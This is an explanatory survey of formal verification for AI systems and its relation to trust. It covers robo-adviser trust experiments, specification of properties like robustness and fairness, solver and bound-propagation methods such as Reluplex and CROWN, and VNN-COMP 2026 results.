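If a developer proves that a system has some property, calibrated users should trust it more for that property. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether people do in a preregistered online experiment with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much an adviser should invest for them. One group had an AI adviser and received no information about quality checks. A second group was told that TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars, had certified the same AI adviser. A third was told that the AI adviser had been mathematically proved to work correctly, and a fourth had a human adviser.

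| | AI, no information | AI, certified | AI, formally verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Perceived own understanding (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

People's trust did not differ significantly among the three AI advisers, and neither did the amount they invested. The paper's tests therefore don't support the idea, raised as a question in its subtitle, that verification is "decisive for investment behavior". The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better, but some of that feeling may have been unfounded, because the description explained very little about formal verification.

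The investment's result affected people's judgement of the adviser far more than a claimed proof covering every possible customer did. After five imaginary years, half the participants learned that the adviser had made 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year. They rated its dependability 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though the text also attributed the outcome to the market.

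This result calls for caution, partly because nobody stood to lose real money. Each description of a quality check also included a disclaimer about what the check left open, which may have weakened the effect. Participants had only the bank's word that the proof existed, so ignoring it may have been reasonable. However, Tausch and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and others in which a seal guaranteeing a mathematical proof also failed to raise trust, although people considered such a seal more important than seals for transparency or training data.

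A label saying that someone has checked an AI's output can earn trust when people know who that person is. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students described how they used AI-written study materials labelled as checked by an expert. They trusted the tutor who had checked the materials, whom they knew from class, rather than the AI model. The students' accounts can't establish how large the effect was. The paper also warns that such a label may keep reassuring students after the checking becomes careless, and recommends recording what someone checked and when.

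If a formal-verification label does raise trust, it could raise it too much. Tausch and colleagues cite research on an early web seal that covered a shop's business practices and security but led customers to expect better products. Similarly, a "mathematically proven" sticker on the braking car might lead its driver to trust the car on wet roads, which the proof did not cover.

### Bringing users and regulators into verification

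In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, Salehi Fathabadi argues that proofs fail to produce trust because almost nobody can read them. A railway operator does not understand formulas in temporal logic (a notation for statements about what happens over time), and an inspector struggles with the output of proof software. She describes train operators who distrust a control system proved never to cause a collision, because they can't tell why it acts as it does. They override it, which reduces safety. In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (2026), she calls the result "certification theatre", in which a system meets its formal requirements but the people affected still lack understanding, control and anyone to hold accountable.

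Her remedy is participatory verification, which has four steps. First, workshops establish what users and other affected people value. At a road junction run by software, for instance, residents might insist that pedestrian safety always comes before traffic flow and that drivers can override any routing decision. Second, specialists write these values as formal constraints, and the participants check that the constraints mean what they intended. Third, a verifier tests whether the system's model satisfies the constraints in every case. Finally, the specialists explain in ordinary language what they have proved and under which assumptions, and participants can challenge those assumptions. She also proposes that verifiers check whether trust adapts properly to evidence, and that responsibility for a bad outcome be divided among the vehicles and controllers involved.

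The proposal addresses a weakness of formal verification, since a proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions. Pedestrians might well have told the designer of the braking car that stopping for stationary obstacles was not enough. But proof alone can't show that a system meets some of the proposed constraints. One requires a "comprehensible" explanation for every routing decision, which only experiments with people can test. Salehi Fathabadi also acknowledges that a few workshop participants may not represent millions of users, whose values conflict.

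There is little evidence for the diagnosis and none yet for the remedy. *The Trust-Safety Divide* cites a survey in which only 44% of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI, but that figure is for AI in general, not formally verified systems. The example of the train operators comes without data. The 2026 paper describes its junction as an illustration and reports no implementation or trial. A 2023 research agenda, *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems*, had already called for formal methods based on how users understand trust. The experiment by Tausch and colleagues supports the narrower claim that telling laypeople about a proof does not by itself make them trust a system more. It did not test whether helping to choose what was proved would have increased their trust in the adviser or made that trust more accurate.

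The complaint also applies less to regulators than to drivers. A regulator can employ specialists to examine a proof and then trust the specialists' method, which is what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust. *The Trust-Safety Divide* itself notes that the aerospace and automotive industries rely on formal methods for safety certification. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers, such as banks choosing a robo-advisor, may respond to verification where their customers do not, but have not yet tested this.

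## How does "trustworthy" become a property that can be checked?

A wish such as "the car should brake for people" can be checked only after an engineer turns it into a specification, a precise statement of the property the system must satisfy. Ordinary programs often have natural specifications. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the examples of termination (the program eventually finishes) and freedom from deadlock. It adds that it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. For example, nobody has written a formula that separates images showing a pedestrian from all others.

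In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) advise engineers to specify how the whole system should behave, without defining the network's task exactly. For example, a pedestrian is hard to define, but engineers can easily define the distance between a moving car and the nearest object.

### A requirement for the whole car

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the requirement for an automatic braking system in roughly this form:

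G [moving ⇒ distance > Δ]

G stands for "globally" and means "at every moment", and ⇒ means "if … then". In words, whenever the car is moving, its distance from any obstacle is greater than a minimum Δ. The notation is signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. It has three main operators:

- G φ: the statement φ holds at every moment.
- F φ ("finally"): φ holds at some moment, now or later.
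- φ U ψ ("until"): φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does eventually hold.

An interval attached to an operator limits it to a stretch of time. With its 30-metre threshold and 3-metre error bound, the braking car described earlier should satisfy

G [distance ≤ 27 ⇒ F[0, 0.1] braking]

which means that whenever the obstacle is within 27 metres, the brakes are on within a tenth of a second.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses a version of the logic that measures by how much a car satisfies or violates a formula. If the distance must always stay above 5 metres, a run with a minimum distance of 6.5 metres scores +1.5, and a run with a minimum of 4 metres scores −1. A search program can adjust the simulated conditions to lower the score, and a score below zero means it has found a failure.

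Such formulas often allow or forbid things their writers didn't intend. With Δ at 5 metres, the car is forbidden to park 2 metres behind another. To rule out a car that is safe only because it never moves, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines an "avoid" property with a "reach" property: no run may enter an unsafe state, and every run must eventually enter a goal state. A designer worried about violent braking for shadows could add G [hard braking ⇒ distance < 60], but each of these repairs deals only with a fault that somebody has thought of.

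### Four properties of a network

Engineers also want to check the network by itself. Since they can't define its task, they mostly compare its outputs with one another instead of with the truth. In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's output for input x.

Local robustness is the most studied of these properties. It means that no change to an input within a stated size alters the network's answer:

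for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, class of f(x′) = class of f(x)

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. If x is a photograph with brightness levels from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the formula covers every image made from x by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to two levels. The braking car's network outputs a distance instead of a class, so its version of the formula would limit the change in the estimated distance to, say, half a metre. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits this into the usual scheme of system, environment and property by treating the attacker who alters the input as the environment.

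The property is local because it concerns one photograph. The survey by Seshia and colleagues also gives a global form, which requires any two inputs that are close together to produce similar outputs. Requiring identical outputs would be too strict, because a long series of tiny changes can turn a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an empty road, and a useful network has to change its answer at some step.

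Small changes to pixels are also a poor model of what happens on a road. The survey therefore proposes "semantic" robustness, in which small changes to the scene, such as the position of a cyclist, lead to small changes in the output. Which changes the network should ignore depends on its task. Wing points out that a network for detecting cars on the road should ignore a dent in a car's side, but one for inspecting cars on a production line should not.

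Monotonicity means that more of something never lowers the output:

for all x₁ and x₂, if x₁ ≤ x₂ then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

For a network that scores loan applications, x₁ ≤ x₂ could mean that two applicants are alike except that the second earns more. The second applicant must then score at least as high as the first.

Fairness has many definitions. One of them, demographic parity, requires the same approval rate in every group:

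Pr(f(X) = approve, given group a) = Pr(f(X) = approve, given group b)

Here Pr means probability and X is an applicant picked at random, so the same network can satisfy the formula for one population of applicants but not another.

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that trains the network. For any two training sets Z and Z′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible results,

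Pr(train(Z) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(train(Z′) ∈ S)

In this formula, ε limits how much one person's records can change the probability of any result, not how much pixels can change. At ε = 0.1, the records can change a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1, so someone who inspects the finished network learns little about whether a particular person's records were in the training set.

A single altered photograph can disprove local robustness, but disproving monotonicity takes two applicants, and disproving demographic parity takes a whole population, because no individual decision shows that two rates differ. Computer scientists call properties that compare several runs of a system "hyperproperties", and the standard tools handle them badly. Most verifiers for neural networks read specifications in a language called VNN-LIB. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), VNN-LIB was designed with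 local robustness in mind and cannot express hyperproperties or properties of several networks at once. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) also finds that users cannot write all the specifications they want in VNN-LIB. Users can sometimes work around this by joining two copies of a network into one larger network.

Monotonicity is difficult more because of the language needed to state it than because of the mathematics. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In the worst case, checking such a network for monotonicity, or for one kind of fairness, is in the same complexity class as checking that its outputs stay within given bounds. Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted through the training data,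 is almost certainly harder, because the check must determine both whether a trigger exists and whether that same trigger works on every input.

### Why a proof about the network is not a proof about the car

Suppose an engineer proves that tiny changes to the pixels never change the braking car's distance estimate by more than half a metre. The network is robust to those changes, but it may still overestimate every distance by 10 metres when the sun is low. In that case, the car starts braking at most 20 metres from the obstacle, although it needs 25 metres to stop, and hits the obstacle at 32 km/h or more.

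A network can also lack robustness without endangering anyone. If a slight change to one image taken 80 metres from the obstacle makes the network overestimate the distance, the car still has dozens of readings left before it needs to brake.

Dreossi and colleagues designed their search to find classifier mistakes that lead to safety violations. One program simulates the car twice, first with an imaginary classifier that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. Comparing the results shows where the network's mistakes could affect safety. Another program searches those situations for images that the real network misclassifies, and the first program checks whether each mistake leads to a violation. Without this narrowing the search would be hopeless, since there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on braking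 systems that used two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. They acknowledge that the method can find failures but cannot prove that there are none.

To prove the whole car safe, engineers need a contract between its parts. For the braking car, the contract is the 3-metre error bound, which must itself be proved. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes work on such "perception contracts", in which engineers calculate how accurate perception must be for the system to be safe. To show that a network meets its contract, they need a description of the images it will encounter.

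### Putting the data into the claim

Traditional properties cover every possible input. For example, a program might return a positive number for every integer x. For a camera network, this range is too wide, because most arrangements of pixels are meaningless static with no true distance to estimate. The photographs that the developers have already collected are too narrow a range, because the network's purpose is to handle new ones. Wing therefore puts the data into the claim:

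D, M ⊨ P

M is now the trained model, and D describes the data, including data the model has not yet encountered. D could be a probability distribution or a random process that generates inputs. Wing suggests that P should hold for a class of distributions, but only those that real-world phenomena produce. For instance, a hiring tool trained on one population of applicants should also be fair to similar populations in future, so someone has to define "similar" formally.

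For the braking car, the claim might be

for every D in the class, if x comes from D, Pr(|f(x) − true distance| ≤ 3 metres) ≥ 0.999

The class could contain a distribution for each combination of weather, road and time of day. This claim is weaker than the original braking proof's assumption that the estimate is *always* within 3 metres. At ten readings a second, one failure in a thousand means a bad reading every 100 seconds on average. Bad readings may also come in clusters, because successive images are alike. The original proof therefore no longer applies, and the engineer needs a probabilistic one.

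Wing also points out that describing unseen data can be circular. Engineers have to make assumptions about the data, and these may be the same ones they made when building the model. A team that collected few photographs with low sun because it believed such conditions were rare would probably also write a D in which they are rare. The network could then pass verification and still fail when the sun is low.

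Wing proposes two solutions. Engineers could check D by a different method, such as the statistical tools for judging how well a model fits data. Or they could start with a description simple enough for a person to inspect, then refine it as verification reveals problems, changing D, M or P where necessary. Both help, but statistical tools can compare D only with data already collected, and refinement corrects only the problems that verification finds. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* takes the statistical approach, checking a temporal property on a set of possible systems consistent with the observed data and measuring how valid the modelling assumptions are. According to notes from a lecture by Wing, how to specify unseen data was still an open question in June 2025.

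### Five challenges, and which have moved

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues list five obstacles to proving AI systems correct:

1. Environment. Engineers may be unable even to list everything that matters in city traffic. If their model lets other road users do anything at all, the verifier reports a flood of crashes that would never happen.
2. Specification. It is unclear what would count as a correct specification for a task such as recognising people.
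3. Modelling the learned system. A network is a large and complicated object, and it may change as it learns from new data.
4. Scalable engines. Verification software has to handle probabilities and continuous motion, and to generate realistic data for training and testing.
5. Correct-by-construction design. Ideally, developers would build a system to satisfy its specification from the start instead of checking it afterwards.

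Work on the environment and the engines has advanced most since 2022. Akinwande and colleagues studied a car much like the one in the example. One network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a camera image, and another controls the brakes 20 times a second. For the proof, the team replaced the camera with a small network that generates images. Its inputs include a few physical quantities that represent differences in conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. These ranges turn "every image the camera could produce here" into a set that a verifier can handle.

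Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. On a greyscale version of the problem with an older image generator, the best previous method had left 3,868 cells undecided. Their method decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. On a colour version with the new generator, the method had decided over 80% of the cells after 550 hours and had not yet analysed most of the rest.

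These results are still far from applicable to a real car. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels and come from a simulator, and no proof connects the generated images to any actual camera. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler type. With about 10 hours of computing per network, they verified 120 cells using the simpler network and only 10 using one of the original type and size, but the simpler network's distance errors were more than twice as large. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

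Researchers have made some progress on modelling learned systems, partly by leaving out their internal details. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) represents the perception network by how likely each output is in each state of the system, because verifying networks directly generally works only for those of modest size. Correct-by-construction methods also exist for small networks. *SMiLE* (2025) provably enforces monotonicity, robustness and fairness, but its network for monotonicity has no layer wider than 64 units. Specification has progressed least. *The CAISAR Platform* finds that research still centres on robustness and describes the need for more expressive specification languages as urgent.

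### Trust itself as a formula

Some logicians formalise trust instead of trustworthiness. They treat it as a relation between agents (which may be people or programs) and use software to check whether the relation holds. In *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024), an agent's trust in another concerns a particular property of that other agent, much as Jacovi and colleagues tie trust to a contract.

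Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, write Tᵢ(Γ, φ) for "agent i trusts the group Γ to bring about φ". In slightly simplified notation, their definition is

Tᵢ(Γ, φ) holds exactly when Kᵢ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xφ holds and φ ∈ Iⱼ for every j in Γ

Kᵢ means "agent i knows that", where an agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xφ means that the group Γ can act so that φ is true at the next step, whatever everyone else does. Iⱼ is the set of outcomes that agent j intends. In words, i trusts the group with a task if i knows that the group can do it and every member intends to.

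Under this definition, trust depends on an agent's present ability, regardless of its record. Akintunde and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that has completed all its previous trips but does not deserve trust for the next one because its battery is low. They also show that adding a member to a trusted group can remove that trust, since the new member may intend the opposite outcome.

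Suppose the driver of the braking car can't tell whether the lens is dirty, and the car can't brake reliably if it is. He then doesn't know that the car can brake, so the formula is false, even if he trusts the car in the everyday sense and is reading messages at the time. The formula describes when trust would be justified, so it is closer to assurance than to the attitude that Lee and See defined.

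*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) stays closer to human trust, which it treats as one agent's subjective evaluation of another's ability to complete a task. Its logic treats competence and willingness separately and can express statements such as "A will eventually trust B with probability at least p". No algorithm can decide every question in the full logic, so the paper also identifies restricted versions that a computer can check. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) starts from an abstract model of trust and gradually adds details such as the agents' knowledge.

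It is unclear how well these logics would work for real AI systems. Akintunde and colleagues illustrate their definition with a toy problem in which a sender transmits a single bit over an unreliable channel. The definition covers only one step of action. It also assumes that agents declare their intentions publicly, though Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what an AI system intends is an open problem. It isn't obvious that "intention" means anything for a network that estimates distances.

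### Where the formula and the wish part ways

Some desirable properties can be formalised in several reasonable ways that cannot all hold at once. For fairness, Wing cites results by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how such a conflict arises. Suppose 60% of the applicants in group a would repay a loan, but only 30% of those in group b. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates for the two groups. Another definition requires the lender to approve the same share t of the people who would repay in each group, and the same share w of those who would not.

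Under the second definition, the approval rate is 0.6t + 0.4w in group a and 0.3t + 0.7w in group b. These rates are equal only if t = w. To satisfy both definitions, the lender would have to approve people who will default at the same rate as people who will repay, which defeats the purpose of assessing them. Someone has to choose which definition to drop, because a verifier can't, and any later proof of "fairness" covers only the definition they keep.

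Other desired properties have no accepted formula, including transparency, ethics and harmlessness, a common aim for chatbots. A developer could require that a chatbot never use words on a certain list, or that a second program rate every answer below some level of harm. Software can check both conditions, but neither accounts for who is reading, and a true statement about the dose of a medicine might help a nurse but endanger a child.

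Even an accepted formula can hold for reasons unrelated to the wish behind it. A network that gives the same output for every input is useless, but it can satisfy four such formulas. It is locally robust because changing the pixels never changes the output, and monotonic because a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. It satisfies demographic parity because it approves everyone or no one. It is also perfectly private if its developer fixed the output before looking at any data. In the braking car, if the network always estimated 40 metres, the brakes would never come on.

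Less extreme cases are harder to notice. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving the most reliable 45% of one group and a random 45% of the other, which few people would call fair. The four formulas only compare a network's outputs with one another, so they don't check whether the outputs are right. A developer can add accuracy as a separate requirement, but must then state which data it applies to, and so needs a trustworthy D.

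## How is a neural network proved to have a property?

A specification gives a formula and a set of inputs, and the verifier must prove that the formula holds for every input in the set. There are far too many inputs to test one by one, so verifiers use the network's structure.

Each unit in a network computes a sum of the previous layer's outputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and applies a simple function to the total. Most verification research concerns the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without ReLUs, the whole network would be one linear formula, and its largest output would be easy to find. Each ReLU unit is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero), and the network is linear only as long as no unit changes state. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of states.

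A network with two ReLUs is enough to compare the main methods:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. But verification requires a method that also works on networks too complex to understand by inspection.

### Handing the network to a solver

The exact approach writes the network as a list of constraints and asks a solver for a counterexample, here an x between −1 and 1 for which y > 1.5. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. In this case there are only four combinations to check:

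- If only the first ReLU is active, x is positive and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If only the second is active, x is negative and y = −x, which is also at most 1.
- If both are active or both inactive, x can only be 0, so y = 0.

No combination of active and inactive ReLUs allows y > 1.5, so the proof is complete. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 such combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

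*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that usually avoids most of this work. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The solver represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It starts from values that may break some constraints and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, because a ReLU whose input can't be negative needs no splitting. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

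Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and were a candidate to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs, while earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

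Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining four. A third property failed on 35 networks, and the counterexamples revealed a fault in the specification. Katz and colleagues report that the failures were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

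Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which makes it unlikely that any method is fast on every network. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since one only has to run the network on it. Finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a famous logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, the solver receives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and has to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. A small piece of network can compute whether a clause holds:

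1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

Here a, b and c are 1 if the corresponding part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds up the results for all n clauses, so the network can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. Some extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any given network can produce a given output could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. Nobody has found a quick way to solve them all, and most computer scientists believe there is none. But this result is about the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify.

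### Bounding the output

A verifier can calculate a range that the output cannot leave, instead of searching for a counterexample. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) studied it in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

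In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these intervals gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, which is correct but does not prove that y ≤ 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is too loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on the same x and could both equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

For a larger layer, the verifier works with the midpoint and half-width of each range. It multiplies the midpoints by the weights, and the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, the new midpoint is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 and the new half-width is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The unit's value therefore lies between −3 and 2. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

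These bounds are fast to compute, but they are often too loose to prove anything about an ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have tight bounds by penalising the worst outputs that the intervals allowed and gradually raising the permitted change to the input from zero. A developer who plans to verify a network can therefore make the task much easier by training for it, although this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

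Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN. Suppose the number z going into a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative l and a positive u. CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so

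ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds these, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1. Linear bounds therefore prove the claim at once, where intervals failed. In a deep network, the verifier substitutes such lines backwards through the layers until it has a formula that depends only on the input. CROWN also handles curved functions such as the sigmoid, choosing lines for them in a similar way.

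The choice of slopes can greatly affect the bound. To bound y from below in the example, the verifier uses the lower lines. If it picks slope 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, it gets y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y ≥ −1. With equal slopes, x cancels and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. Later versions of CROWN therefore adjust the slopes automatically to make the bound as tight as possible, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) explains.

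Even the best slopes sometimes fall short. Take another network with the same input range:

f = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

The largest value of f is 0.5, at x = 0.5. However, the best upper bound these lines can give is 0.75, so they can't prove, for example, that f ≤ 0.6.

### Splitting the problem

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into parts and bound each one separately. This is called branch and bound, and it works as follows:

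1. Calculate a bound for the whole set of inputs. If it is tight enough, the property holds.
2. If not, try some inputs. If one violates the property, report it as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the set and repeat these steps on each part.

The interval method can prove the bound in the original example if the input range is split on the sign of x. If x lies between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so ReLU(−x) = 0 and y = ReLU(x) ≤ 1. If x lies between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and y = ReLU(−x) ≤ 1. The two cases cover every x in the range, so y ≤ 1, which proves that y ≤ 1.5.

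The same split completes the proof for f. When x is negative, both ReLUs output zero and f = 0. When x is positive, the first ReLU outputs x, and a lower line with slope ½ for the second gives f ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a ReLU. Splitting inputs suits the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, but not image networks, which have thousands. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) showed that several earlier methods were special cases of branch and bound, and found that splitting on ReLUs worked on image networks where earlier methods often failed.

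Branch and bound is complete if it can keep splitting until it has fixed every ReLU, because each remaining part is then linear and a solver can settle it exactly. In the worst case, this still takes 2^n parts for n ReLUs. In practice, speed depends on how quickly the verifier can bound each part. Older programs solved a separate linear optimisation problem for each part. *Fast and Complete* (2020) instead used linear bounds in the style of CROWN, which a graphics processor can calculate for many parts at once. *Beta-CROWN* then introduced an efficient way to include the splits in the bounds. This work led to α,β-CROWN, which is now the leading verifier.

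### What the best verifiers can do

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual contest called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. The organisers then rescale the points so that each set of problems counts equally.

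The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The table gives the results of the four leading tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting.

| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
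| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% |

α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. It had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck was a new program that its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It solved almost as many problems as a program with years of research behind it.

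The 94% is a share of the contest's problems, and verifiers may answer a different share of the questions an engineer might ask. Researchers propose the problems, and the competing teams vote on which to include. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 sets. The problems also have to be within reach of current tools, or the contest couldn't distinguish between the tools. However, the proposers of several sets made the contest harder by removing the problems that basic linear bounds could already solve.

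The range of networks gives a better idea of what is feasible:

| Networks | Size | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | 186 checks of the properties that Katz and colleagues wrote |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, 68,000 to 76,000 weights | 200 checks of robustness to changes of one brightness level |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | 200 checks of robustness |
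| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million weights, about 150,000 inputs | 18 checks, some of which alter a single pixel |

Checks on the small networks have become faster. In 2017, some of the ACAS Xu checks took days, and others never finished. The contest now allows just under two minutes for each.

VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but if only one pixel can change, most of its ReLUs may never switch state. A proof about one pixel is therefore much easier than you would expect from the network's size, and also much less useful. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, are harder to verify because they combine numbers in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do. The contest's vision transformers are tiny, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another set of problems uses networks that classify sentences, but these are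 also small, with about 4,000 weights each.

### The price in accuracy

Developers usually report robustness as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. For one of the contest's problem sets, the proposer used recent methods to train networks to be verifiable, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

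| Images and permitted change (ε) | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
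| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At ε = 2/255, the normal CIFAR-10 network classifies 83.54% of the photographs correctly, but only 66.04% with a proof. Training a network to withstand larger changes also lowers its standard accuracy. At ε = 8/255, standard accuracy falls to 57.19%, which would be unacceptable for most purposes, and certified accuracy falls to 35.49%. Progress at that size has been slow. Gowal and colleagues had already certified about 32% in 2018, though with a different network and verifier.

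In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ran out of time. These cases may or may not be robust, so certified accuracy is only a lower limit on true robust accuracy. At ε = 2/255, the true figure is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the normal network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network might therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

The 66.04% figure means that for 6,604 of the 10,000 test photographs, the network gives the right answer and no change of up to two brightness levels per number can alter it. This guarantee is narrow, because two levels are less than 1% of the brightness range, and a shadow or a slight turn of the camera changes many pixels by far more.

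The figure also doesn't apply to any particular new photograph. If new photographs resemble the test set, the network should be provably right on about two-thirds of them, but someone has to run the verifier on each one to find out which. Even then, the proof shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct, because new photographs don't come with the right answers attached as the test photographs did. The check may also take 1,000 seconds, which is far too slow to run on the road in the braking car, where the network processes ten images a second. Much faster checks exist, but they usually certify fewer inputs or, like randomised smoothing, give a statistical guarantee instead of a certain one.

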